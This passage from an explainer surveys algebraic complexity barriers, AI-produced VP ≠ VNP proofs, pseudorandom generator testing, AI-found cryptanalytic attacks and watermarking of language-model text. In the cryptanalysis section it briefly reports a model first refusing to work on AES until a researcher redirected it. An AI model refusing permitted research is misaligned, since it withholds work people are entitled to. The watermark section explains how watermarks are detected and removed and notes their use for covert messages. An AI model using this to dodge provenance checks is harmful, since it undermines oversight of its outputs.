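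An *algebraically natural proof* uses a nonzero polynomial D in the N coefficients. D must have a circuit of size polynomial in N, be 0 on every polynomial with small circuits, and be nonzero on the polynomial we want to prove hard. Largeness holds automatically because a nonzero polynomial is rarely 0 at a random point. If D has degree 100 and we choose each coefficient at random from a million values, the probability that D is 0 is at most one in 10,000.

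Two groups set out this framework in 2017 (Forbes, Shpilka and Volk; Grochow, Kumar, Saks and Saraf). There would be a barrier if every nonzero D with small circuits were nonzero on some polynomial that also has small circuits. The polynomials with small circuits would then fool every such D, much as pseudorandom functions fool efficient tests.

The evidence for this is weaker than in the Boolean case, because no standard cryptographic assumption implies it. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk proved it for several restricted kinds of D. But in 2020, Chatterjee, Kumar and colleagues found an efficient D that is 0 on all polynomials in VP whose coefficients are small integers, such as −1, 0 and 1. A follow-up by Kumar and colleagues showed, however, that no efficient D is 0 on all of VNP if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size.

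A different kind of evidence comes from logic. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (October 2026) shows that VNC², a fairly weak system of reasoning, can prove the known rank-based lower bounds for constant-depth algebraic circuits. These proofs arrange data about a polynomial in a matrix and show that small circuits can only produce matrices of low rank. If an algebraic analogue of a conjecture by Krajíček and Razborov is true, VNC² cannot prove lower bounds for VP, and proving them would require logically stronger ideas. The first proofs of a lower bound for VP appeared a month after the paper.

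### VP ≠ VNP

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, both with versions in Lean. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))).

Aaronson gives OpenAI's exponent as 5/4 instead of 4/3, and the best known upper bound as roughly 2^n.

The new bound grows only slightly faster than polynomials. Ignoring the constant hidden by Ω and using base-2 logarithms, it equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). This is n³ when n is 2^27, about 134 million, and reaches n^10 only when n is 2^1000. With OpenAI's exponent, it would reach n^10 at n = 2^10,000. The new bound was still a large advance. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the earlier record for the permanent of an m × m matrix was on the order of m² log m, hardly more than the m² steps needed to read the matrix.

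Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, gives the Anthropic paper's title as "VP ≠ VNP over every field". The permanent is easy to compute in characteristic 2, so the separation there needs a different polynomial.

The result also limits how efficiently permanents can be written as determinants. Changing the sign of the top-right entry turns the 2 × 2 permanent into a determinant of the same size. For the 3 × 3 permanent, the smallest determinant that works is 7 × 7. The new bound shows that the size needed grows faster than any polynomial. Proving this was the first goal of geometric complexity theory, a long research programme, but neither company's proof uses its methods.

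According to Computational Complexity's post on the result, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's *asymptotic spectrum*, a theory that compares algebraic objects by what their large powers can be converted into. The proof uses it to split the problem into two cases, then handles one with a rank argument and the other by diagonalization. Aaronson's first impression was that the two companies' techniques are similar, in that both compress something in a highly non-trivial way and finish with a diagonal argument.

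A rank argument without the diagonalization would usually be algebraically natural, because low rank means that certain determinants are 0, and an efficient circuit can compute a determinant. The discriminant in the quadratic example is −4 times the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix of coefficients. Aaronson writes that diagonalization "is what should let these arguments evade" the natural proofs barrier. He also expects there to be an explanation of how the arguments avoid an algebraic form of relativization, but says he doesn't know it yet.

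The proofs do not rule out the algebraic barrier, since there may still be no efficient D that is 0 on all of VP. They don't settle the barrier for VNP either, because the result of Kumar and colleagues requires the permanent to be exponentially hard, and the new bound is far below exponential. If the conjecture about VNC² is true, the new proofs must use reasoning beyond that system.

### P versus NP remains open

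VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, or even its own closest Boolean counterpart. Fortnow identifies that counterpart as the statement that Boolean circuits of polynomial size and depth of order (log n)² cannot solve every problem in #P, the class of problems that count solutions to NP problems. This counterpart is weaker than the statement that NP needs more than polynomial-size circuits, but proving it would still be a major result.

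Boolean circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. One sign of this is that deciding whether a Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in NP, even if the circuit has just two layers. By contrast, we can decide whether a circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial by evaluating it at random points, since a nonzero polynomial is rarely 0 at such points.

An implication in the opposite direction is known for circuits whose only constants are 1 and −1. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* cites Bürgisser's result that if VP and VNP were equal for such circuits, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size Boolean circuits. A proof that some problem in NP needs superpolynomial-size Boolean circuits would therefore also separate VP from VNP for circuits with only these constants.

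In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge called the new methods a powerful tool whose range researchers still have to work out, and that Varun Kanade of Oxford says P versus NP will need new mathematical methods. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that the problem was still open and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Nine days earlier, Aaronson had written that he had no idea whether a proof would come the next day or in a year.

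## How strong real testers are

The definition of a secure generator covers every efficient test, including tests that nobody has thought of, but people who check a real generator can run only the tests they know. How strongly a pass supports the generator's security depends on the quality of those tests, which varies widely.

### Statistical test batteries

The US standards institute NIST publishes a battery of fifteen tests in SP 800-22. The simplest counts the ones in a sample. In a million random bits, the count typically differs from 500,000 by about 500. The test rejects a sample if the difference exceeds 1,288, which happens to truly random bits 1 percent of the time. Other tests look for runs of equal bits or repeated patterns. TestU01, a software library that L'Ecuyer and Simard published in 2007, is stricter. Its largest battery, BigCrush, runs 106 tests on about 2^38 numbers.

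The Mersenne Twister passes nearly all of these tests. Matsumoto and Nishimura published this generator in 1998, and Python's standard random module still uses it. It stores 624 words of 32 bits. At each step it combines a few of the stored words into a new one, scrambles the new word's bits and outputs the result. If the starting state is random, any 623 consecutive outputs are jointly uniform, apart from a negligible deviation, so even a test with unlimited time could not reliably distinguish them from random words. But the scrambling is reversible, so anyone who has 624 consecutive outputs can undo it on each of them, recover the whole state and predict every later output.

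The batteries mostly miss the Mersenne Twister's linear structure because they use too little data in the one test that could find it. Every output bit is the sum modulo 2 of a fixed set of state bits, so about 40,000 outputs are enough for the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm to find a rule for the sequence of their first bits. The Twister passes NIST's version of the test, which runs the algorithm on blocks of at most 5,000 bits, but fails BigCrush's, which runs it on about 400,000.

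A longer battery would not solve the problem. Suppose a generator encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with AES, using a key printed in its manual. Its output should pass every test in both batteries, yet anyone with the manual can predict all of it.

### A standard with a secret

In 2006, NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator with a similar weakness, except that its documentation did not include the key. It uses an *elliptic curve*, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point P by a number s means adding s copies of P. Recovering s from P and sP is the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem, and no published method solves it efficiently on an ordinary computer.

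The standard fixes two points, P and Q. From a state s, the generator computes sQ and outputs its x-coordinate without the top 16 bits. The x-coordinate of sP becomes the next state.

Some number d satisfies P = dQ. A person who knows d can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits and multiply each resulting candidate for sQ by d. The correct candidate gives the next state, because d · sQ = sP, and checking against the next output shows which candidate that is. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the two points could know d. Anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced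 Q with a different point.

The generator also had a flaw that a tester could exploit without knowing d. Only about half of all numbers are x-coordinates of points on the curve, so a string is more likely to be output if more of its 65,536 completions are valid. By a rough estimate, a test that counts the valid completions has an advantage of 0.0016 on one output. Cryptographers published this kind of test in 2006. Detecting the generator this way would take a few hundred thousand outputs, while a tester with d needs two.

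### Neural networks as testers

A neural network can search for a test on its own, given enough labelled examples. Gohr tried this in 2019 on Speck, a small cipher that has 22 rounds in the version he used. Each example was a pair of ciphertexts. In half of the pairs, the two plaintexts differed in one particular bit, and in the other half they were unrelated. Gohr trained the networks on ten million pairs and then used them to classify new pairs.

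The network was right 92.9 percent of the time on five rounds, 61.6 percent on seven and 51.4 percent on eight. An accuracy of p corresponds to an advantage of 2p − 1, so the advantages are 0.86, 0.23 and 0.03. The best test that uses only the difference between the two ciphertexts is right 59.1 percent of the time on seven rounds. The network could do better because it also had the ciphertexts themselves. Gohr used his networks to recover keys from eleven rounds in about 2^38 steps, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack that used a similar amount of data. Benamira and colleagues later matched the networks' accuracy without a neural network, by using statistics from the rounds just before the last one.

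More recent experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In 2025 Tao, Doshi and colleagues trained them on *linear congruential generators*, which produce each number from the last by the rule

x_(t+1) = a · x_t + c modulo m.

When the modulus was fixed, the transformers learned to continue sequences with values of a and c that were not in the training data, for moduli as large as 2^32. When the modulus was also new, they succeeded up to 2^16. Classical algorithms have solved this problem since the 1980s, so the result concerns what a network can learn.

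Tao and Barkeshli then tested transformers on *permuted congruential generators*, which hide their state by shifting, rotating and cutting off its bits before each output. With up to 50 million parameters and 5 billion tokens of training data, the transformers predicted these generators almost perfectly for moduli m up to 2^22, even when each output was a single bit. Tao and Barkeshli report that some of these tasks are beyond published classical attacks. However, the number of outputs a transformer needed grew like √m, and for moduli above 2^20 the training worked only if it included smaller moduli. NumPy's default generator is of this type and has m = 2^128, so a transformer would need around 2^64 outputs to predict it if the same scaling held.

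### Attacks that language models found

Language models can also read the literature on a cipher and design an attack, as human cryptanalysts do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found, each for about $100,000.

The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, and the model found one. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had set as a challenge, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key dropped from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic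 weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the running time as 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores.

The attack takes exponential time and could not break the larger keys meant for real use. But it halves the effective key length, so HAWK, whose main attraction was its compactness, would need keys twice as long. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

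Finding, developing and checking the HAWK attack took 60 hours. The supervising researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how the model should keep track of its ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The second attack was on AES with seven of its ten rounds. At one stage, earlier attacks had to look up each of 256 values in a large table. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, and the net gain is a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages under the same key. At 10^12 encryptions a second, collecting them would take more than a trillion years.

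At first the model refused to work on the problem, on the grounds that AES was too well studied. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and sent only three more substantive messages over the next three days. Checking the result took far more human effort than finding it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct, because nobody can run it to see whether it recovers the key, as anyone can with the HAWK attack.

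Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 and runs in under an hour. The model improved known attacks on the hash function SHA-1 and the stream cipher Salsa20 by a factor of less than ten.

Most of these targets were weakened versions, but in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to attack published constructions at the parameters their designers had chosen, and eight of them failed. In one electronic voting protocol, for instance, a voter under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. The agents proposed many attacks, nearly all wrong, and the workflow kept only those that passed an exact computation and a control. None of the eight failures came from solving the underlying hard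 problem. In some, an algebraic step exposed a relation that the construction was supposed to hide. In others, a source did not have the distribution its designers had claimed, which is the kind of fault a distinguisher is meant to detect.

Public-key systems, in which strangers agree on a secret over an open channel, are probably more exposed to this kind of search than ciphers such as AES. They need a problem with rich mathematical structure, and there are only a few candidates. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) contrasts this with one-way functions, which designers can build in many unrelated ways by scrambling the input thoroughly. It also mentions an August 2026 attack on McEliece, a public-key scheme nearly 50 years old. AI helped with the proof, and by preliminary estimates the attack brings the computation needed to find a key below NIST's threshold. Pseudorandom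 generators and pseudorandom functions need only one-way functions, so they could remain secure even if every public-key system failed.

### Lattices and withheld results

On 27 November, Aaronson announced in *Every call* (2026) that the AI companies would soon release a major result in theoretical cryptanalysis. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers who knew about the result, had published a cryptographic hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known. A hash is hard to invert when the input is random, but a title is not random, and Michael DeBono recovered this one by using language models to guess plausible titles (Aaronson, *Now It Can Be Told*, 2026).

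Anthropic released the paper on 30 November. It concerns *learning with errors*, a problem about telling two sources apart. One source picks a secret list of numbers s, then outputs random lists a, each with the sum of the products a_i · s_i modulo q, plus a small random error. The other source outputs the same kind of lists with random numbers in place of the sums. The current US standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers use a structured version of this problem, in which the numbers come in blocks of length n with algebraic relations between them.

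According to CIRG, the new quantum algorithm takes time n^(O(log n)) for a fixed number of blocks. This grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm is not efficient by the usual definition. But it grows far more slowly than 2^(n^ε) for any fixed ε > 0, so the structured problem no longer has subexponential hardness against quantum attackers. Aaronson concludes that cryptographers can no longer consider the problem hard for quantum computers.

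The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, for which n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64. This formula leaves out constants that greatly increase the total, and CIRG estimates that an attack on even the smallest keys would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The speed-up also comes from increasing n, whereas the standards reach higher security levels by adding blocks and keeping n at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who already use the standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement carries a greater risk of mistakes.

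CIRG and Aaronson think improvements are likely or at least common in such cases. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack on the unstructured problem even for quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three companion papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) slightly weakened the unstructured problem. It gives a test for ordinary computers that separates the two sources in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)), for certain ranges of q and of the errors. At n = 1,000, ln ln n is about 1.9. The proof requires independent random lists, so it does not apply directly to ML-KEM.

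Some attacks are now known only to a few people. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The official American and British target is the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Published attacks have always been only a lower limit on what the best testers can do, and the best testers can now certainly do more than those attacks show.

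### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 produced a new test for *local* generators, in which each output bit depends on a constant number k of seed bits. For such a generator, deciding whether some seed produces a given string is an instance of *k-SAT*, the version of 3-SAT that allows up to k variables per clause.

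For example, suppose an output bit is x_1 ⊕ x_2·x_3 and its value in the sample is 1. Of the eight settings of the three seed bits, four give 0, and we exclude each of these with one clause. The clause "x_1 or x_2 or x_3" excludes the setting 000. A seed of a million bits and an output of two million bits give a formula with a million variables and eight million clauses. If the formula has a solution, the sample is an output of the generator. By the seed-counting argument, a test that checks whether the formula has a solution has an advantage of at least 1/2, and here it is almost 1.

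OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm runs in time 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) times a polynomial. Computational Complexity explains that the same bound holds for k-SAT with any fixed k. The algorithm also counts the solutions. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0, no local generator with an n-bit seed can resist all attacks that run in time 2^(cn). Before October, it was reasonable to hope for this level of security. The constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation that use local generators need only subexponential hardness, which the new algorithm does not threaten.

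The algorithm divides the variables into groups and, according to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), has to balance three kinds of work. Each variable added to a group doubles the time it takes to count solutions within that group. Smaller groups are faster to count but leave more combinations of summary values to go through. Using fewer summaries requires computing more rates of change. The proof shows how to keep all three amounts of work far below 2^n at once. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an elementary 18-page proof by Mazor and Pass that Cook (2026) reports on in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

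For a seed of a million bits, the saving is negligible in practice. With base-2 logarithms, log n is 19.9, its square root is 4.46 and log log n is 4.32. The exponent is then

1,000,000 · 4.32 / 4.46 ≈ 967,000,

compared with 1,000,000 for trying every seed. Natural logarithms would give about 706,000. The formula doesn't specify the base because the O hides a constant factor, and that factor matters more than the base. If it is 3, the exponent is above two million even with natural logarithms, and trying every seed is faster. An older algorithm solves 3-SAT in time of about 1.307^n, which is 2^386,000 at this size and beats all of these figures.

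*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* calculates that with a hidden constant of 3, the new bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^126 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A better choice of constants would not make the method practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that no algorithm in a class that includes all the known constructions gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

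The saving also disappears if the formula needs many extra variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural formula for connectedness has about n · log n variables for a network of n points. With that many variables, the exponent in the bound is about n · √log n · log log n, which is more than n.

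The same thing happens with most ciphers. A formula for a general circuit needs roughly one extra variable per gate. AES has a 128-bit key but thousands of gates, so solving the formula is much harder than trying all 2^128 keys. But the result does extend somewhat beyond local generators. Computational Complexity reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that the new algorithm speeds up the search for solutions that a simple machine, the multitape Turing machine, can check in time T, so that the search takes time 2^(o(T)). A generator that such a machine can run in time proportional to n therefore also lacks 2^(cn) security.

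Slower generators could still be as secure as possible. Ilango and Lombardi, in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, call a family of generators *optimally secure* if no attack does better than guessing seeds, up to a polynomial factor. An attacker with time T would then have an advantage of at most about T/2^n. They prove that such families exist if subexponentially secure indistinguishability obfuscation exists and no method is much better than exhaustive search at certifying that a general circuit never outputs 1. The second assumption concerns circuits of any polynomial size, for which the new algorithm gives no speed-up.

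Researchers quickly applied the algorithm to public-key cryptography. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT derive a non-quantum attack on structured learning with errors. The attack takes subexponential time if the errors come from a small enough range, but it would start to help only at astronomically large problem sizes.

Other papers apply the method to discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, where the best general attack had taken exponential time. After the third of these appeared on 24 November, social media posts claimed that someone had broken ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. 菅野 worked through that paper's procedure for P-256, a standard curve with about 128 bits of security, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*. One step of the procedure, which tries every combination of certain values, takes far more computation than the entire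 usual attack.

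## Hidden structure in model outputs

A language model chooses each word partly at random. A company that runs the model can replace this randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function that uses a secret key. The text then carries a signal, called a *watermark*, that the company can detect with the key. If the watermark is well designed, a reader without the key cannot detect it in any feasible amount of time.

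### Undetectable watermarks

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines undetectability with a version of the oracle game for pseudorandom functions. A tester can send any prompts, one after another, to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or the watermarked one. The watermark is *undetectable* if, for a randomly chosen key, every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage in telling these two cases apart.

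An undetectable watermark cannot noticeably reduce the quality of the text. If it made the model's programs crash more often, for instance, a tester could detect it by running the programs and counting the crashes. Publishing the key would make the watermark detectable, but the text would stay just as good for every use that doesn't involve the key.

A useful watermark must also almost never appear in text written without the key, because a false alarm could mean accusing a student of cheating. The detector has to work from the text and the key alone, since it usually has no access to the prompt and so cannot work out how likely the model was to choose each word.

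### Aaronson's scheme

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson outlined a scheme he had designed while on leave at OpenAI. At each step, the model gives every possible next token i a probability p_i. A pseudorandom function turns the last few tokens and the candidate i into a number r_i between 0 and 1. According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), the program then outputs the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

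If the r_i were truly random, this rule would choose token i with probability exactly p_i. This is because −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i, and the rule picks the token whose event comes first. The rule therefore changes only the source of the randomness, not the model's probabilities.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely, with r = 0.9 for the first and r = 0.3 for the second. The program outputs the first. The detector later recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − r). The first token scores 2.30, while the second would have scored 0.36.

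In text without the watermark, r is a uniformly random number and the average score is 1. In marked text with two equally likely tokens at each step, r is the larger of two such numbers and the average score is 1.5. Over 64 tokens, the total for unmarked text averages 64 with a standard deviation of 8. The total for marked text averages 96, which is four standard deviations higher. A detector that flags totals above 80 would be wrong about 3 percent of the time on either kind of text. With 256 tokens, the gap doubles to eight standard deviations. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in OpenAI's prototype.

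The signal is stronger when the model has more options. With ten equally likely tokens, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.93. If one of two tokens has probability 0.9, the average is only about 1.26, and reaching a gap of four standard deviations takes roughly 250 tokens. If the next token has probability 1, the average is 1, the same as for unmarked text.

### Repeated contexts

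A tester can detect Aaronson's scheme when the same context occurs twice. The numbers r_i depend only on the key, the candidate token and the last few tokens, so the program makes the same choice again if the probabilities are the same. Suppose a tester asks for a coin toss twenty times, with the same few tokens before each answer. Twenty fair tosses all agree with probability 2^−19, about one in 500,000, but the watermarked model gives the same answer every time.

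A fresh random number for each response would solve this, but the detector would need to know the number. Christ, Gunn and Zamir get this number from the response. Their program chooses the first tokens with real randomness and adds up −log₂ p, where p is the probability of each token it chose. This sum is the *empirical entropy* of the text so far, or roughly the number of random bits that went into it. Once the sum reaches the security parameter, say 128, the program uses the text up to that point as an extra input to the pseudorandom function for all later tokens.

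Any given opening with 128 bits of empirical entropy has a probability of at most 2^−128. Among 2^40 responses (about a trillion), the chance that two share such an opening is at most 2^−49. The pseudorandom function therefore almost never receives the same input twice, whatever prompts the tester chooses. Nothing in the text marks where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible end point and checks whether the remaining text has an unusually high score.

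The proof of undetectability assumes only that one-way functions exist, but the guarantee of detection requires a lot of text. In the version that works on excerpts, an excerpt of L bits must have an empirical entropy of at least (8/ln 2) · λ · √L, where λ is the security parameter. For λ = 128, this requires about 2.2 million bits even if every bit is a fair coin toss. That is about 130,000 tokens at the 17 bits per token needed for GPT-4's vocabulary. The detector may succeed on shorter excerpts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

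### Why some entropy is needed

If a user asks for the first hundred prime numbers, there is only one right answer, and a watermark would have to change it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir prove a general version of this limit. If a scheme marks a noticeable fraction of outputs with empirical entropy of at most t bits, a tester can detect the watermark in time that grows exponentially with t. Any prompt has at most 2^t such outputs (1,024 when t = 10), so the tester can estimate how often each one occurs with and without the watermark.

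High average entropy does not guarantee that an undetectable watermarking scheme can mark most of a model's responses. Suppose a model stops immediately 99 percent of the time and otherwise outputs a very long random string. Making the string longer raises the average entropy without limit, but the scheme can still mark at most about 1 percent of the responses.

Even when the responses have plenty of entropy, the watermark is hidden only from testers with limited computing time. An unlimited tester could find it by collecting a polynomial number of responses and running the detector on them with every possible key.

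Christ, Gunn and Zamir also prove that undetectable watermarks can be removed from the output of any model that lets users specify how a response begins. At 2023 prices, their general method would have cost about $960 for an 8,000-token response from GPT-4, compared with $0.48 for the response alone. But Aaronson acknowledged that his scheme would fail if someone simply had another AI paraphrase the text.

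### Pseudorandom codes

The repaired scheme tolerates few edits, because changing one token in the opening changes every later value of the pseudorandom function. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) solves this problem with a new kind of error-correcting code, the *pseudorandom code*. Like any error-correcting code, it adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed, but its codewords also look like random strings to every efficient observer without the key.

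To watermark a response, the program uses a fresh codeword in place of random bits. Suppose the tokens are single bits and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.9. If the codeword bit is 1, the program outputs 1. If it is 0, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8. The codeword bit looks like a fair coin toss, so the output is 1 with probability 0.9 overall, the same as in the model. The output matches the codeword bit 60 percent of the time. The detector treats the text as a corrupted codeword, here with 40 percent errors, and tries to decode it. Edits to the text add more errors.

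The code of Christ and Gunn hides parity relations like the one in the earlier eight-bit program. The key lists many small sets of positions, each of which has an even sum in every codeword before the encoder flips some bits at random. If a fraction η of the bits are wrong by the time the detector receives them, a set of t positions still has an even sum with probability

½ + ½ · (1 − 2η)^t.

For η = 0.1 and t = 3, this is 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for a random string. For t = 20 it is only 50.6 percent, and the detector needs over 100,000 sets for the difference to reach four standard deviations. The difference stays detectable only if t is at most on the order of log n, where n is the codeword length.

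The proof that codewords look random needs one of two assumptions. The first is that *learning parity with noise* is hard even for algorithms that run in time 2^(O(√n)). In this problem, which resembles learning with errors but uses bits, a tester must distinguish random linear equations modulo 2, a fixed fraction of which are wrong, from equations with random answers. The second is that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve either this problem or *planted XOR*, in which a tester must decide whether random data contains a hidden sparse parity relation.

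These assumptions are stronger than the existence of one-way functions, and there is evidence that something like them is necessary. Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, show that almost no general-purpose cryptographic tool is enough to build a code that tolerates a constant fraction of random errors, if the security proof uses the tool only as a black box. One-way functions are enough if the tolerated fraction shrinks towards zero as the codewords get longer. Watermark designers cannot easily avoid the problem by using something other than a code, because *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that any robust, undetectable watermark yields a pseudorandom code.

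### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Small hidden sets are easier to find than a long key. There are at most about n^t sets of t positions, so when t is about log n, a tester can search them all in time n^(O(log n)). Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* that every earlier pseudorandom code had a weakness of this kind, so none had subexponential hardness.

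One construction starts with codewords from a standard error-correcting code, then secretly shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position, and adds random errors. The *permuted codes conjecture* states that the result looks random to efficient testers, and it may hold even with subexponential hardness. The conjecture is false in general if any of the three steps is left out. Two proven results give partial evidence for it. A number of codewords proportional to log n are together statistically close to uniform, and read-once branching programs cannot detect the structure.

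The new code uses a binary alphabet and tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the person making the edits knows the key. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle than substitutions because they shift every later symbol. The tolerated fraction is small, on the order of α^7 for text with an average entropy of α per token, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 1/2, α^7 is below 1 percent.

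*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older assumptions of Christ and Gunn and constructs the first binary pseudorandom code that tolerates edits and has a public encoding key. Anyone can embed the watermark, but detecting it requires a separate secret key. A codeword of n symbols tolerates n^(1−c) edits, for any fixed c between 0 and 1. With c = 1/4 and a million symbols, that is about 32,000 edits, or 3 percent. The percentage falls as n grows.

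Low entropy is another obstacle to watermarking. Christ, Golowich and colleagues estimate that realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, while earlier schemes that tolerate many edits generally needed entropy per word that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The watermark in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) requires only one bit of empirical entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens. Assuming subexponential hardness of learning parity with noise, it survives random substitution of almost half the tokens, but it does not have the same guarantee against an editor who chooses which tokens to change.

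As Christ and Gunn point out, the same theorems also allow people to exchange covert messages in ordinary-looking text.

### Measured detectability

Most watermarks available today have no proof of undetectability. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could detect them by sending prompts and reading the replies. They tested 13 settings from three watermark families on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

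*Red-green* watermarks make a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary more likely at each step, depending on the last few tokens. The test for these watermarks asked a model to complete a sentence with one of four fruits. It combined ten sentence beginnings with nine endings and collected 100 answers for each combination. A preference that changed with the ending in the same way for different beginnings was evidence of a watermark.

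*Fixed-sampling* watermarks reuse one secret list of random numbers and start at a random place in the list for each reply. A list of 2,048 entries allows at most 2,048 different replies to the same prompt. A sample of 1,000 replies should contain only about 791 different ones, while an unmarked model should almost never repeat a reply if the replies are long enough. The test therefore counted repeats among 1,000 replies of 50 tokens each.

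The third family stores recent contexts in a cache and turns the watermark off when one recurs, to avoid the problem of repeated contexts. The same question can therefore have different answer probabilities before and after the cache is cleared. The test used 150 queries to look for such a change.

Each test gives a p-value, the probability of evidence at least as strong as that observed if there is no watermark of the relevant family. In 89 of the 91 combinations of model and watermark, the matching test had a median p-value below 0.05. The two exceptions were red-green settings on Qwen2-7B. No test had a median below 0.05 on an unmarked model or on a watermark from another family. The tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively at late 2024 prices.

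The tests found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, although they could have missed an unfamiliar design. Google DeepMind later deployed the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini app. Gloaguen and colleagues applied SynthID-Text to the open model Gemma-7B, and the red-green test detected it with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor.

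None of the 13 settings satisfies the definition of undetectability, so these results don't contradict the theorems. Gloaguen and colleagues could not test the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, which was too slow to be practical. They did test a version of Aaronson's scheme that adds a watermark only after high-entropy contexts. It was harder for outsiders to detect, but it also gave the key holder a weaker signal. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) still presents two separate constructions, a practical one and a theoretical one with a proof of undetectability.

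Proofs based on long keys also provide little evidence of security at the sizes people can use. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Christ and Gunn's code at realistic lengths. For some settings, the watermark could be detected without the secret key in about 2^22 operations, which takes a computer less than a second. The version for images had less than 46 bits of security. Its designers had trained a neural network to recognise marked images, without success.

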